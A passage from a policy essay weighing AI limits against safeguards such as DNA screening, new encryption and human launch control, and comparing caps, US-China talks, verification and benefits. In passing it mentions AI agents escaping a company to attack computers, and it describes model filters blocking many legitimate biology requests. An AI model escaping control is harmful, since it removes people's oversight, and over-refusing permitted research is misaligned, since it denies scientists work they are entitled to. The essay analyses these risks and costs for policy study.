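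AI companies have a reason to prefer rules for another industry to rules for their own. But Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* notes that the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed too. Companies that already screen may welcome a law that makes their competitors pay for screening too.

Voluntary screening has had serious gaps. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested it by ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. AI can also redesign a dangerous protein so that its DNA looks unfamiliar. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that screening software missed many such designs. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

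Even excellent screening software is of little use unless nearly every seller runs it. Suppose nine companies in ten screen their orders and catch 97 percent of the dangerous ones. An attacker who chose a company at random would fail about 87 percent of the time, but a determined attacker would look for the company that did not screen.

In the United States, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar are the main sponsors of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Cotton introduced on January 29, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA makers to screen their orders and customers. It would also create a program for testing security tools and order a review of the government's existing powers. It would exempt materials that clearly pose no hazard.

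Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains that the executive branch had designed a screening policy for federally funded science, but Congress still needed to act to cover everyone else. A private buyer could still look for an American company that did not screen.

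Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that an American law might lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty. The UK, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures. None of these laws or measures would stop a government that makes its own DNA, or a laboratory employee who already has access to a dangerous pathogen.

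### New encryption and control of nuclear launches

Organizations can protect themselves against quantum code-breaking by replacing RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first three standards for this purpose in August 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key. Its security relies on a problem similar to solving a large set of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. Computers can easily solve the equations without the errors, but nobody knows a fast method that works with them, even for a quantum computer.

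This safeguard does not require limits on AI or quantum computers, or cooperation from attackers. It can spread quickly where a few companies control the software. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in late 2025 that more than half of the human-generated traffic it carried used the new kind of key exchange. Old industrial equipment will take much longer to change.

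The new methods could still have undiscovered weaknesses. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke a different candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Many systems therefore combine a new method with an old one, so an attacker has to break both.

Organizations also need to switch well before a code-breaking machine exists, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital takes five years to change its encryption, and its records must stay private for 20 years. A record it sends just before the change is complete, in year 5, must stay secret until year 25. If a code-breaking machine appears in year 10, anyone who recorded that message could read it 15 years too early.

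The best-known safeguard for nuclear weapons is human control of launches. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and did not provide for inspections. It also did not specify how far leaders may rely on AI for the information they use to decide.

Requiring two independent warning systems to agree would help. For example, one could use satellites to detect a missile's heat and the other could use radar to detect the missile itself. In the earlier example, the chance of an attack on a given day was one in a million and the system gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, so about 99 percent of its alarms were false. Two independent systems with that record would both give a false alarm on one day in 100 million. If both detected every real attack, about 99 percent of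 their joint alarms would be real. Most of this benefit would disappear if the same AI program interpreted both signals and made the same mistake twice.

### Limits that are already law

The EU and California both regulate frontier AI, but neither limits how large models can be or how fast they can be developed. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents. MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

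The EU also has stronger powers. It can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and it forbids some uses of AI, such as certain systems that score people on their social behavior. In October 2026, it opened its first inquiry under the Act into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Linford's newsletter. But the Act does not cover systems that governments use only for military purposes, so it does little about AI in nuclear command.

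In the United States, federal AI legislation has largely stalled, as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). That could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Amodei's five principles and the Sanders-Casar bill were still proposals in early December 2026.

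The American government has already limited who can use some models. In spring 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that no law gave the White House specific authority to block the model, so Anthropic could in theory have refused. Export controls have more legal force. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with them, according to Fortune. Trump also signed an executive order asking companies to submit frontier models for safety inspections, which Semafor describes as voluntary.

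These interventions show that a government can restrict access quickly when a few companies control the models. They are a poor substitute for a law with published criteria, because a company cannot prepare for a standard it does not know, and the next administration could stop intervening.

### What each remedy does to the attack rate

According to P3, safeguards and AI's help to defenders will not together cancel the added danger. The attack-rate model can be used to test the part about safeguards by comparing them with a limit on AI. As an invented example, suppose there would be 0.05 successful attacks a year without AI, and AI raises this tenfold to 0.5. A limit that reduced the increase to threefold would bring the rate down to 0.15, while safeguards that stopped 90 percent of attacks would bring it down to 0.05.

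| Remedy | Successful attacks per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 99% |
| Limit on AI | 0.15 | 78% |
| Safeguards | 0.05 | 39% |
| Perfect ban on AI | 0.05 | 39% |
| Limit and safeguards | 0.015 | 14% |

The safeguards in this example cancel the whole increase, so P3 is false. They do as well as a perfect ban, which would remove all of AI's help to attackers but leave the danger that existed before. When governments combine the safeguards with a limit, the rate falls below the original 0.05, because safeguards also stop attackers who do not use AI. For example, a DNA company that refuses a dangerous order protects people regardless of where the customer learned to use the DNA.

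Good safeguards also reduce the value of a limit. Without them, the limit prevents 0.35 attacks a year, or about one every three years. With them, it prevents only another 0.035 a year, or about one every 29 years. Under P5, the same limit could be worth imposing where safeguards are poor but not where they are good.

The result depends on safeguards stopping 90 percent of attacks. They need to stop 67 percent to cancel a threefold increase and 99 percent to cancel a hundredfold increase. If AI continued to improve and the safeguards did not, P3 could be false one year and true a few years later.

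Several imperfect safeguards can sometimes stop as many attacks as one excellent one. If DNA screening stopped 70 percent of attacks and a second, independent safeguard stopped 70 percent of the rest, the two would stop 91 percent. But safeguards may fail against the same people. An expert with access to a government laboratory could avoid DNA screening and might not need AI either, so combining limits and safeguards would stop fewer attacks than this calculation suggests. If safeguards stopped only 70 percent of the attackers who remained after a limit, the combined rate would be 0.045 instead of 0.015.

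### Where safeguards are not enough

A safeguard works best when people know what they are protecting against and can install it in time. New encryption meets the first condition well, since engineers know which codes are vulnerable and have replacements. DNA screening is also promising because most buyers of DNA have to go through a company that can refuse them. In cases like these, safeguards might be enough without a limit on AI, as long as governments ensure nearly everyone adopts them.

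A limit can be useful even for these technologies if safeguards will arrive late. Suppose that one year from now, AI will raise the rate of successful attacks to 0.5 per year, but safeguards will not be ready for three years. The chance of at least one successful attack during the two years without safeguards is about 63 percent. Delaying the more capable AI by one year would halve that period and reduce the chance to about 39 percent. This supports a temporary limit on pace, which governments could relax once the safeguards were working.

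Safeguards are much weaker against technologies that nobody has foreseen. A DNA company can screen for known toxins and for proteins that resemble them, but it may not recognize a harmful protein unlike any in its database. Inspectors cannot guard the materials for a weapon until they know which materials it needs. General preparations, such as stockpiles of protective masks and better disease surveillance, would help against many pathogens, including new ones, but not against every kind of weapon. Limiting the pace of AI development does not require anyone to predict the invention, so people worried about unforeseen technologies have a better reason to limit AI itself. They still have to argue that such inventions are likely enough to justify a limit.

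States that already own dangerous weapons can exempt their own laboratories from DNA screening and abandon promises to keep humans in control of their missiles. Turner's licenses and a waiting period for commercial models would probably not cover military systems. These states would themselves have to accept restrictions on how they use AI in warning and command systems, and give one another enough information to check compliance.

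## Whether limits on AI would hold

The claim that limits on AI would reduce the danger (P4) would be false if a limit only delayed progress that then arrived all at once, if AI development moved to a country without the limit, or if dangerous abilities soon spread anyway through open-weight models. Two earlier attempts at restraint in biology offer some evidence about which limits last.

### A jump when the limit ends

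If governments capped the size of training runs for three years, chipmakers would keep improving their chips and companies could keep buying them. This buildup of computing power is called a hardware overhang. Once the cap ended, developers could use it for much larger training runs, and their models might advance through several levels of ability in a few months.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a cap on AI would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities only if the cap ended suddenly (or developers evaded it) and developers could catch up with where they would have been without it.

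Epoch AI estimates that the compute a dollar buys has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy about 3.3 times as much compute after three years. Epoch's range of 36 to 66 percent a year gives between 2.5 and 4.6 times as much. If compute per dollar doubled only every two years, the budget would buy about 2.8 times as much.

The jump would be larger if companies also kept adding chips. If the computing power of the largest clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 16 times as large after three years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives that growth rate for the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, so the largest clusters may grow faster or slower.

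Even a company that used the whole 16-fold overhang would be more than a year behind where it would have been without the cap. Epoch finds that developers have increased the compute used to train frontier language models fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 16-fold increase is about 20 months of normal growth, and a 3.3-fold increase is about nine months. Building a gigawatt-scale data center also takes about two years, so a company that had stopped building during the cap could not make a 16-fold jump quickly.

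If AI capabilities jumped after a cap ended, the harm would depend on what defenders need. DNA companies can install screening software during the cap without access to a stronger model, so they would be better prepared for the jump. Software makers are in a worse position, because they need the new models to find the flaws that attackers will use those models to find. For them, three years of progress in a few months could be more dangerous than the same progress spread over three years.

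### Overhang in other technologies

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a researcher searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped progress, the technology's main input kept improving, and progress then caught up.

He found one partial case, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, but engineers kept improving engines and developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite returning to the earlier trend. Progress in optical cables also paused and then caught up, but that pause had a technical cause, because the next generation of cable needed three changes to work at the same time.

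AI Impacts suggests several explanations for the lack of examples. Governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely. A ban may also drive away investors and students, who may not come back when it ends. The makers of the input have less reason to improve it once they lose a large customer. Even advocates of looser nuclear regulation do not expect a full rebound. They hope that construction costs could return to their 1960s level, but do not expect them to fall to where that decade's downward trend would have taken them by now.

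The search is weaker evidence than the number of graphs suggests, because only a graph with a pause imposed from outside can test the idea, and AI Impacts does not count how many of the graphs have one. The best case is also a poor match for AI. Fast cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved regardless of what happened to the record. AI developers, by contrast, are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a strict limit on AI would reduce the money available for better chips and make an overhang smaller. But if the limit applied only to training, companies would still want chips to serve customers with existing models.

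AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is plausible but should not be expected by default, and that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower speed. This seems reasonable for a long, strict limit that discourages investment, but it is less convincing for a short cap on training when demand for chips is so strong.

In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI cited the fear of hardware overhang as a reason to develop AI quickly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by two MIRI researchers, replies that Altman then hurried to build far more hardware. That shows he was inconsistent but does not refute the argument. The page's better reply is that fast development also creates an overhang, because the chips used to train a model can run large numbers of copies as soon as training ends.

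Limiting chips as well as training would shrink the overhang considerably. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so chips added in the past year make up about 70 percent of the total. If governments held sales at the past year's level, the total would roughly triple over three years instead of growing 36-fold. However, limiting chips would also restrict many uses of AI that nobody considers dangerous.

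Governments could instead lift a cap gradually. Doubling the permitted size of a training run every six months would spread a 16-fold increase over two years. AI Impacts recommends that anyone who proposes a cap plan how it will end, and suggests raising it gradually as one option.

### Losing to an unlimited rival

The American government's main objection to limits in 2026 has been that they would help China. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), President Trump had been adamant that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China take the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls a continued American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

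In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) break the case for racing into four assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field, can be built soon. The second is that whoever controls it will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate the world. The third is that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage. The fourth is that some rival is already racing or probably will.

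They then describe the choice as a game between two countries. The table gives one country's payoffs, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

| That country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, according to supporters of racing | 4 | 2 |
| Race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 1 |

With the supporters' numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because hurried development leaves less time for safety research and makes loss of control, preventive war and nuclear escalation more likely. They lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a leader may not get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Rivals could steal its model, train their own on its answers or sabotage its data centers.

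Even with these changes, racing is never worse than holding back if the rival's behavior is fixed. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. The case against racing therefore depends on another of their claims, that a country's choice affects what its rival does. They argue that racing convinces the rival that it must race too, while restraint leaves room for an agreement.

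Holding back would have to make the rival considerably less likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability q if the first country races and r if it holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2q on average and holding back 3 − 3r, so holding back is better only when r is less than two-thirds of q. If China were 90 percent likely to race when the United States did, American restraint would have to reduce that likelihood to below 60 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the payoffs only as a ranking, so the exact threshold means little. But the calculation suggests that unilateral restraint is risky and that an agreement with inspections and penalties would be much safer.

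They also doubt that China is racing. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for the claim in China's public rhetoric or in the available evidence on its investment. They add that countries in a real race would hardly let developers release so many leading models with open weights. This evidence is now more than a year old. They define racing as trying to slow competitors while avoiding slowing one's own development, and American policy has moved closer to that. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers can rent. But the White House has also held back some American models, which a government that cared only about speed would not do.

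Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow development for a while, but they worry that if data centers became too secure for covert sabotage or cyberattacks, only missiles would be left, and a government might fire them at the wrong building.

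The race objection is much stronger against some limits than others. A cap on training or a waiting period slows the development of a country's best models, which is what the American government fears. A limit on who may use a model does not, because the company can keep improving it for approved customers, though it will earn less from it. A terrorist group needs only one capable model from any country that does not restrict its use, even if that country is not in the lead.

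### The talks between the United States and China

A joint limit would answer the race objection, and the US and Chinese governments have started to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical official statements, though the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

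After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

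Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details. This was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

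None of these agreements restricts the size of AI models, the pace of development or who may use them. They are good evidence that China would discuss some restraint, but weak evidence that it would accept a cap on training. An incident channel could still help if AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other.

### How long a limit could delay wide access

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best models of any kind by about four months. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking ability. If a frontier company restricts who may use its new model, attackers may be able to download something comparable only about four months later.

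A cap that covered only American companies could leave software more open to attack. Suppose that, without a cap, an American company would develop a model with a dangerous hacking ability in January, and a foreign developer would release an open-weight model with the same ability in May. If the cap stops only the American company, attackers still get the ability in May, but software makers lose four months in which they could have used the American model to fix their programs. The cap might also delay the open-weight model if its developer would have used American models to help train it. A cap would have to cover open-weight developers everywhere to be sure of delaying attackers.

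A fixed cap on compute, even a worldwide one, would only delay dangerous abilities. Suppose developing an ability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap is 10²⁴, and the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cited. After n years the ability takes 10²⁶ ÷ 3ⁿ FLOP, which falls to the cap after about 4.2 years. With a cap of 10²⁵, this happens after only about 2.1 years. From then on, anyone with enough chips could develop the ability without breaking the rule.

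These delays are uncertain. A cap might slow the search for better training methods, since researchers could no longer test them at large scale, but AI that helps with research could speed up the search. If the required compute fell tenfold a year instead of threefold, the cap of 10²⁴ would delay the ability by only two years.

Cheaper hardware also weakens a fixed threshold, because more people can afford to reach it. In 2025, 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 and would have needed about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If compute per dollar grows 3.3-fold in three years, the same money will buy enough chips to perform that many operations in about seven months. AI Impacts notes that monitoring every training run above a given size becomes harder as the world's total compute grows. If regulators lowered the threshold to keep up with better methods, they would have to watch even more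 people.

A limit on training compute also does nothing about the cost of using a finished model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level on standard tests has fallen about five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, work that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. Prices can fall for reasons other than better training, such as cheaper chips, so an attacker who already has a capable open-weight model could afford far more attempts even if no one were allowed to train a better one.

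### What inspectors could check

An agreement is more likely to last if each side can check whether the other is complying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish this verification from enforcement, which penalizes cheating through measures such as economic sanctions. They say there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to deter a major power.

Very large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch reports that the largest one it knows of has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and that the biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, and electricity companies know how much power each site uses.

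Smaller training runs are much easier to conceal. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 12,000 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would use around 16 megawatts, as much as a small town. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would take about 120 chips and 160 kilowatts, which a company could hide in an office building. Inspectors could therefore police the threshold in California's law, 10²⁶ FLOP, far more easily than MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴. A developer might also try to avoid inspection by spreading one large run over many small sites, although coordinating the sites would slow the run.

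Even at a known site, power use does not reveal whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. Inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to check the developer's records. No arms-control treaty has yet used a system like this, and governments would worry that inspectors might steal the weights.

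Chip factories are a more promising place to start because there are so few. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on them. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory and record which data centers received them, but this would miss the millions of chips already in use. China is also developing its own chips, though Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind.

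Inspectors would find it hardest to detect research into more efficient training, because a small team can test many ideas on modest hardware. A treaty could therefore limit large training runs fairly reliably and still do little to stop discoveries that let smaller runs produce equally capable models.

### Two precedents from biology

In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee worried, for example, that someone might put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not naturally have them. The request was voluntary and covered only certain kinds of recombinant DNA experiments, although AI Impacts describes it as a ban on all of them.

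Scientists appear to have respected the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and recommended replacing it with safety measures that were stricter for riskier experiments. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the following years as researchers found the work less dangerous than they had feared.

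Biological weapons have a less encouraging history. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. Bill Joy later took Nixon's decision as a model for relinquishment. But the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret program until it employed tens of thousands of people, many at supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992.

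Cheating was easier because the treaty had no inspectors and because a plant that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Distrust also contributed to the cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the program who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

American restraint on biological weapons lasted even though the Soviet Union cheated, because the United States gave up little. Nixon already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and his advisers saw little military use for biological ones. The DNA moratorium was also easy to keep. It was brief, it let safer experiments continue, and the scientists it restricted had proposed it themselves. Many of them depended on government grants, so the National Institutes of Health could later make its guidelines a condition of funding. Hardly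 any industry existed to resist, since Genentech, one of the first companies to use recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976.

Restricting who can use AI for advanced virology has several of the same advantages. Most users would lose nothing, approved scientists could continue their work, and a few companies could enforce the rule on their own servers. Open-weight models are the main weakness, because their users do not need anyone's approval.

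A cap on frontier training would require companies and governments to give up much more than the Biological Weapons Convention did. AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year, and governments expect AI to make them stronger. The American and Soviet governments disagreed about the military value of biological weapons, but the American and Chinese governments both want advanced AI. Inspectors would have an easier task than under the convention, since a data center that uses as much power as a city is much easier to find than a secret laboratory. But each government would have more to gain by cheating, so the inspections would have to be much better.

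## The valuable uses of AI and the cost of limits

Even an effective limit on AI would prevent some of the good AI does. P5 is the claim that this loss is worth accepting for a limit but not for a ban. Testing it requires estimating how much good AI does and how much of that good a given restriction would prevent.

### Benefits already delivered

Some of the best evidence for AI's value in medicine comes from breast cancer screening. A team led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with help from AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read the most suspicious. Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists.

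The Lancet published the more important result in January 2026. Cancers that appear between screenings are often aggressive. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. AI therefore saved a great deal of work without making screening worse, and may have made it better. The trial has not shown whether AI reduces deaths.

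The evidence for drugs that AI helped invent is thinner. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target and to design a drug, rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, reported in Nature Medicine in 2025, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The result is promising, but the trial was small and short, and its main purpose was to test safety.

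In science, the clearest success is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. DeepMind and its partners have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of the program's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists still check important predictions in the laboratory.

AI's contribution to some newer results is harder to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have contributed something important, but nobody can tell from the announcement how long the group would have needed without it.

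On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the result stated in the manuscript, and decide whether the result matters.

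The gains at work vary a lot from job to job. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024, compared their answers with payroll records, and found that chatbots saved users only about 3 percent of their time and had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Both studies involved older models, so they probably understate what current ones can do.

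These benefits are real, but none comes close to saving a million lives a year. The case that limits would mean losing very large benefits depends mostly on forecasts.

### Benefits people expect

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a surge in research could greatly extend healthy lives and give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy.

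The main reason to doubt that AI would greatly speed up medicine is the time it takes to test treatments on people. Suppose a company spends four years finding a drug and eight years testing it. If AI cuts the search to one year, the drug arrives after nine years instead of twelve, so making the search four times faster shortens the wait by only a quarter. AI would help more if it could predict which drugs will work, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

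The benefits could be enormous even if the forecasts are only partly right. About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented one death in 60, it would save a million lives a year.

### The same knowledge for a vaccine and a weapon

The ideal limit would block only the dangerous uses of AI, but dual use makes this difficult in biology. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information someone would use to make a biological weapon is also useful for making a vaccine or an antidote, so improvements in health will bring opportunities for misuse.

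In 2023, researchers at Harvard Medical School and the University of Oxford published EVEscape, a program that predicts which mutations would help a virus evade antibodies. A vaccine maker can use these predictions to prepare for future variants. Someone who wanted to defeat an existing vaccine would also be interested in them, and no one can tell from the predictions alone who is using them.

AI companies try to separate users by their requests, but this blocks some legitimate work. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic's Fable passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. A cancer researcher therefore gets a weaker assistant, even though the danger mostly concerns viruses and toxins.

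When attackers are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter stops 99 percent of malicious requests and 1 percent of legitimate ones. It will stop about 1,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one. Companies can block fewer legitimate requests by vetting scientists and giving them fuller access, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do. Amodei has suggested building on the rules that drug companies follow when they handle dangerous material. Vetting works less well for students or small laboratories in poor countries, because they may have good reasons for a request but no well-known institution to vouch for them.

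The overlap is also smaller for medicine as a whole than for vaccines. Heart disease and cancer kill around 30 million people a year, and research on them seldom requires knowing how to make a virus more contagious. There are exceptions, such as the redesigned virus that carries DNA into the brain. But a limit on advanced virology would leave most medical research untouched, unlike a limit on all biology. The overlap is larger in software, since hacking ability increasingly comes with general programming skill.

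### Which benefits need a larger model

How much a limit gives up depends on how many of AI's benefits come from the models it restricts. Most of the benefits so far do not come from such models. The screening software in the Swedish trial does only one job. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 processor cores. Even at full speed, those cores would have performed fewer than 10²² operations, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft agreement requires monitoring. The assistant for customer-support agents used a model from the GPT-3 family. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is below MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴.

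Some specialized models would exceed that cap. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its developers would have needed an exemption. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have affected it.

The enzyme work and the mathematics manuscripts did use leading general-purpose models. Most of the forecast benefits, such as a century of progress in biology within a decade, would need better ones; specialized programs such as those that read mammograms will not deliver them. Stopping all progress at today's models would therefore preserve nearly everything AI has delivered so far but give up most of what its supporters hope for.

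The loss would build up slowly because people have not yet made full use of existing models. Hospitals have to test screening software, connect it to their records and train staff to use it. Factories took about 40 years to reorganize around electric power. If AI spreads at anything like that pace, the benefits of today's models would keep growing for many years under a cap. If AI soon starts doing research largely by itself, the loss from a cap would be much greater, because each new model could bring discoveries that older models would not, however long people used them.

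A cap on model size denies the benefits of better models to everyone who would have used them, whereas limiting who may use a model's virology skills does almost no harm to a patient waiting for a cancer drug.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that AI would save a million lives a year and that a limit delays this by two years, so two million people die whom AI would have saved. If the feared disaster would kill 100 million people, the limit has to cut its probability by 2 percentage points to justify this loss, since 2 percent of 100 million is two million. A narrow limit that loses only 5 percent of the benefit over the same two years would lead to 100,000 deaths and has to cut the probability by 0.1 percentage points.

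| Restriction | Lives lost | Required cut in the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow limit, 5% of the benefit lost for two years | 100,000 | 0.1 points |
| All benefits delayed two years | 2 million | 2 points |
| All benefits delayed ten years | 10 million | 10 points |

These invented figures can also be used to compare a limit with a ban. Suppose the chance of disaster is 3 percent without any restriction, 2 percent with the narrow limit and 0.5 percent with a ban that delays all benefits by two years. The narrow limit prevents an average of one million deaths but loses 100,000 lives, for a net gain of 900,000. The ban prevents an average of 2.5 million deaths but loses two million lives, for a net gain of 500,000, so the limit is better. If the ban lasted ten years, it would lose 7.5 million more lives than it saved.

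The claim that a limit is better than a ban fails if the narrow limit hardly works. If the limit cut the chance of disaster only from 3 percent to 2.9 percent, it would save no more lives than were lost because of it, and the two-year ban would be better. The claim also fails if the disaster is large enough. If everyone would die, the ban's extra 1.5-point reduction in risk would save over 120 million lives in expectation, far more than would be lost by going without AI's benefits for even ten years.

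The ten-year ban would cause 9.9 million more deaths than the narrow limit, not counting deaths from the disaster itself. If the disaster would kill 100 million people, the ban would have to lower its probability by at least 9.9 percentage points more than the limit does to make up for those deaths. If the chance of disaster under the limit is already below 9.9%, the ban is worse even if it eliminates the remaining risk.

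Several things could shift the break-even point:

- Counting years of life instead of lives makes limits easier to justify. If the delayed treatments would give patients an average of 10 more years, while victims of the disaster would lose 40, the two-year delay needs to cut the risk by only 0.5 points.
- Lost income makes limits harder to justify. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so $1 trillion of lost income counts as much as 100,000 lives, or another 0.1 points.
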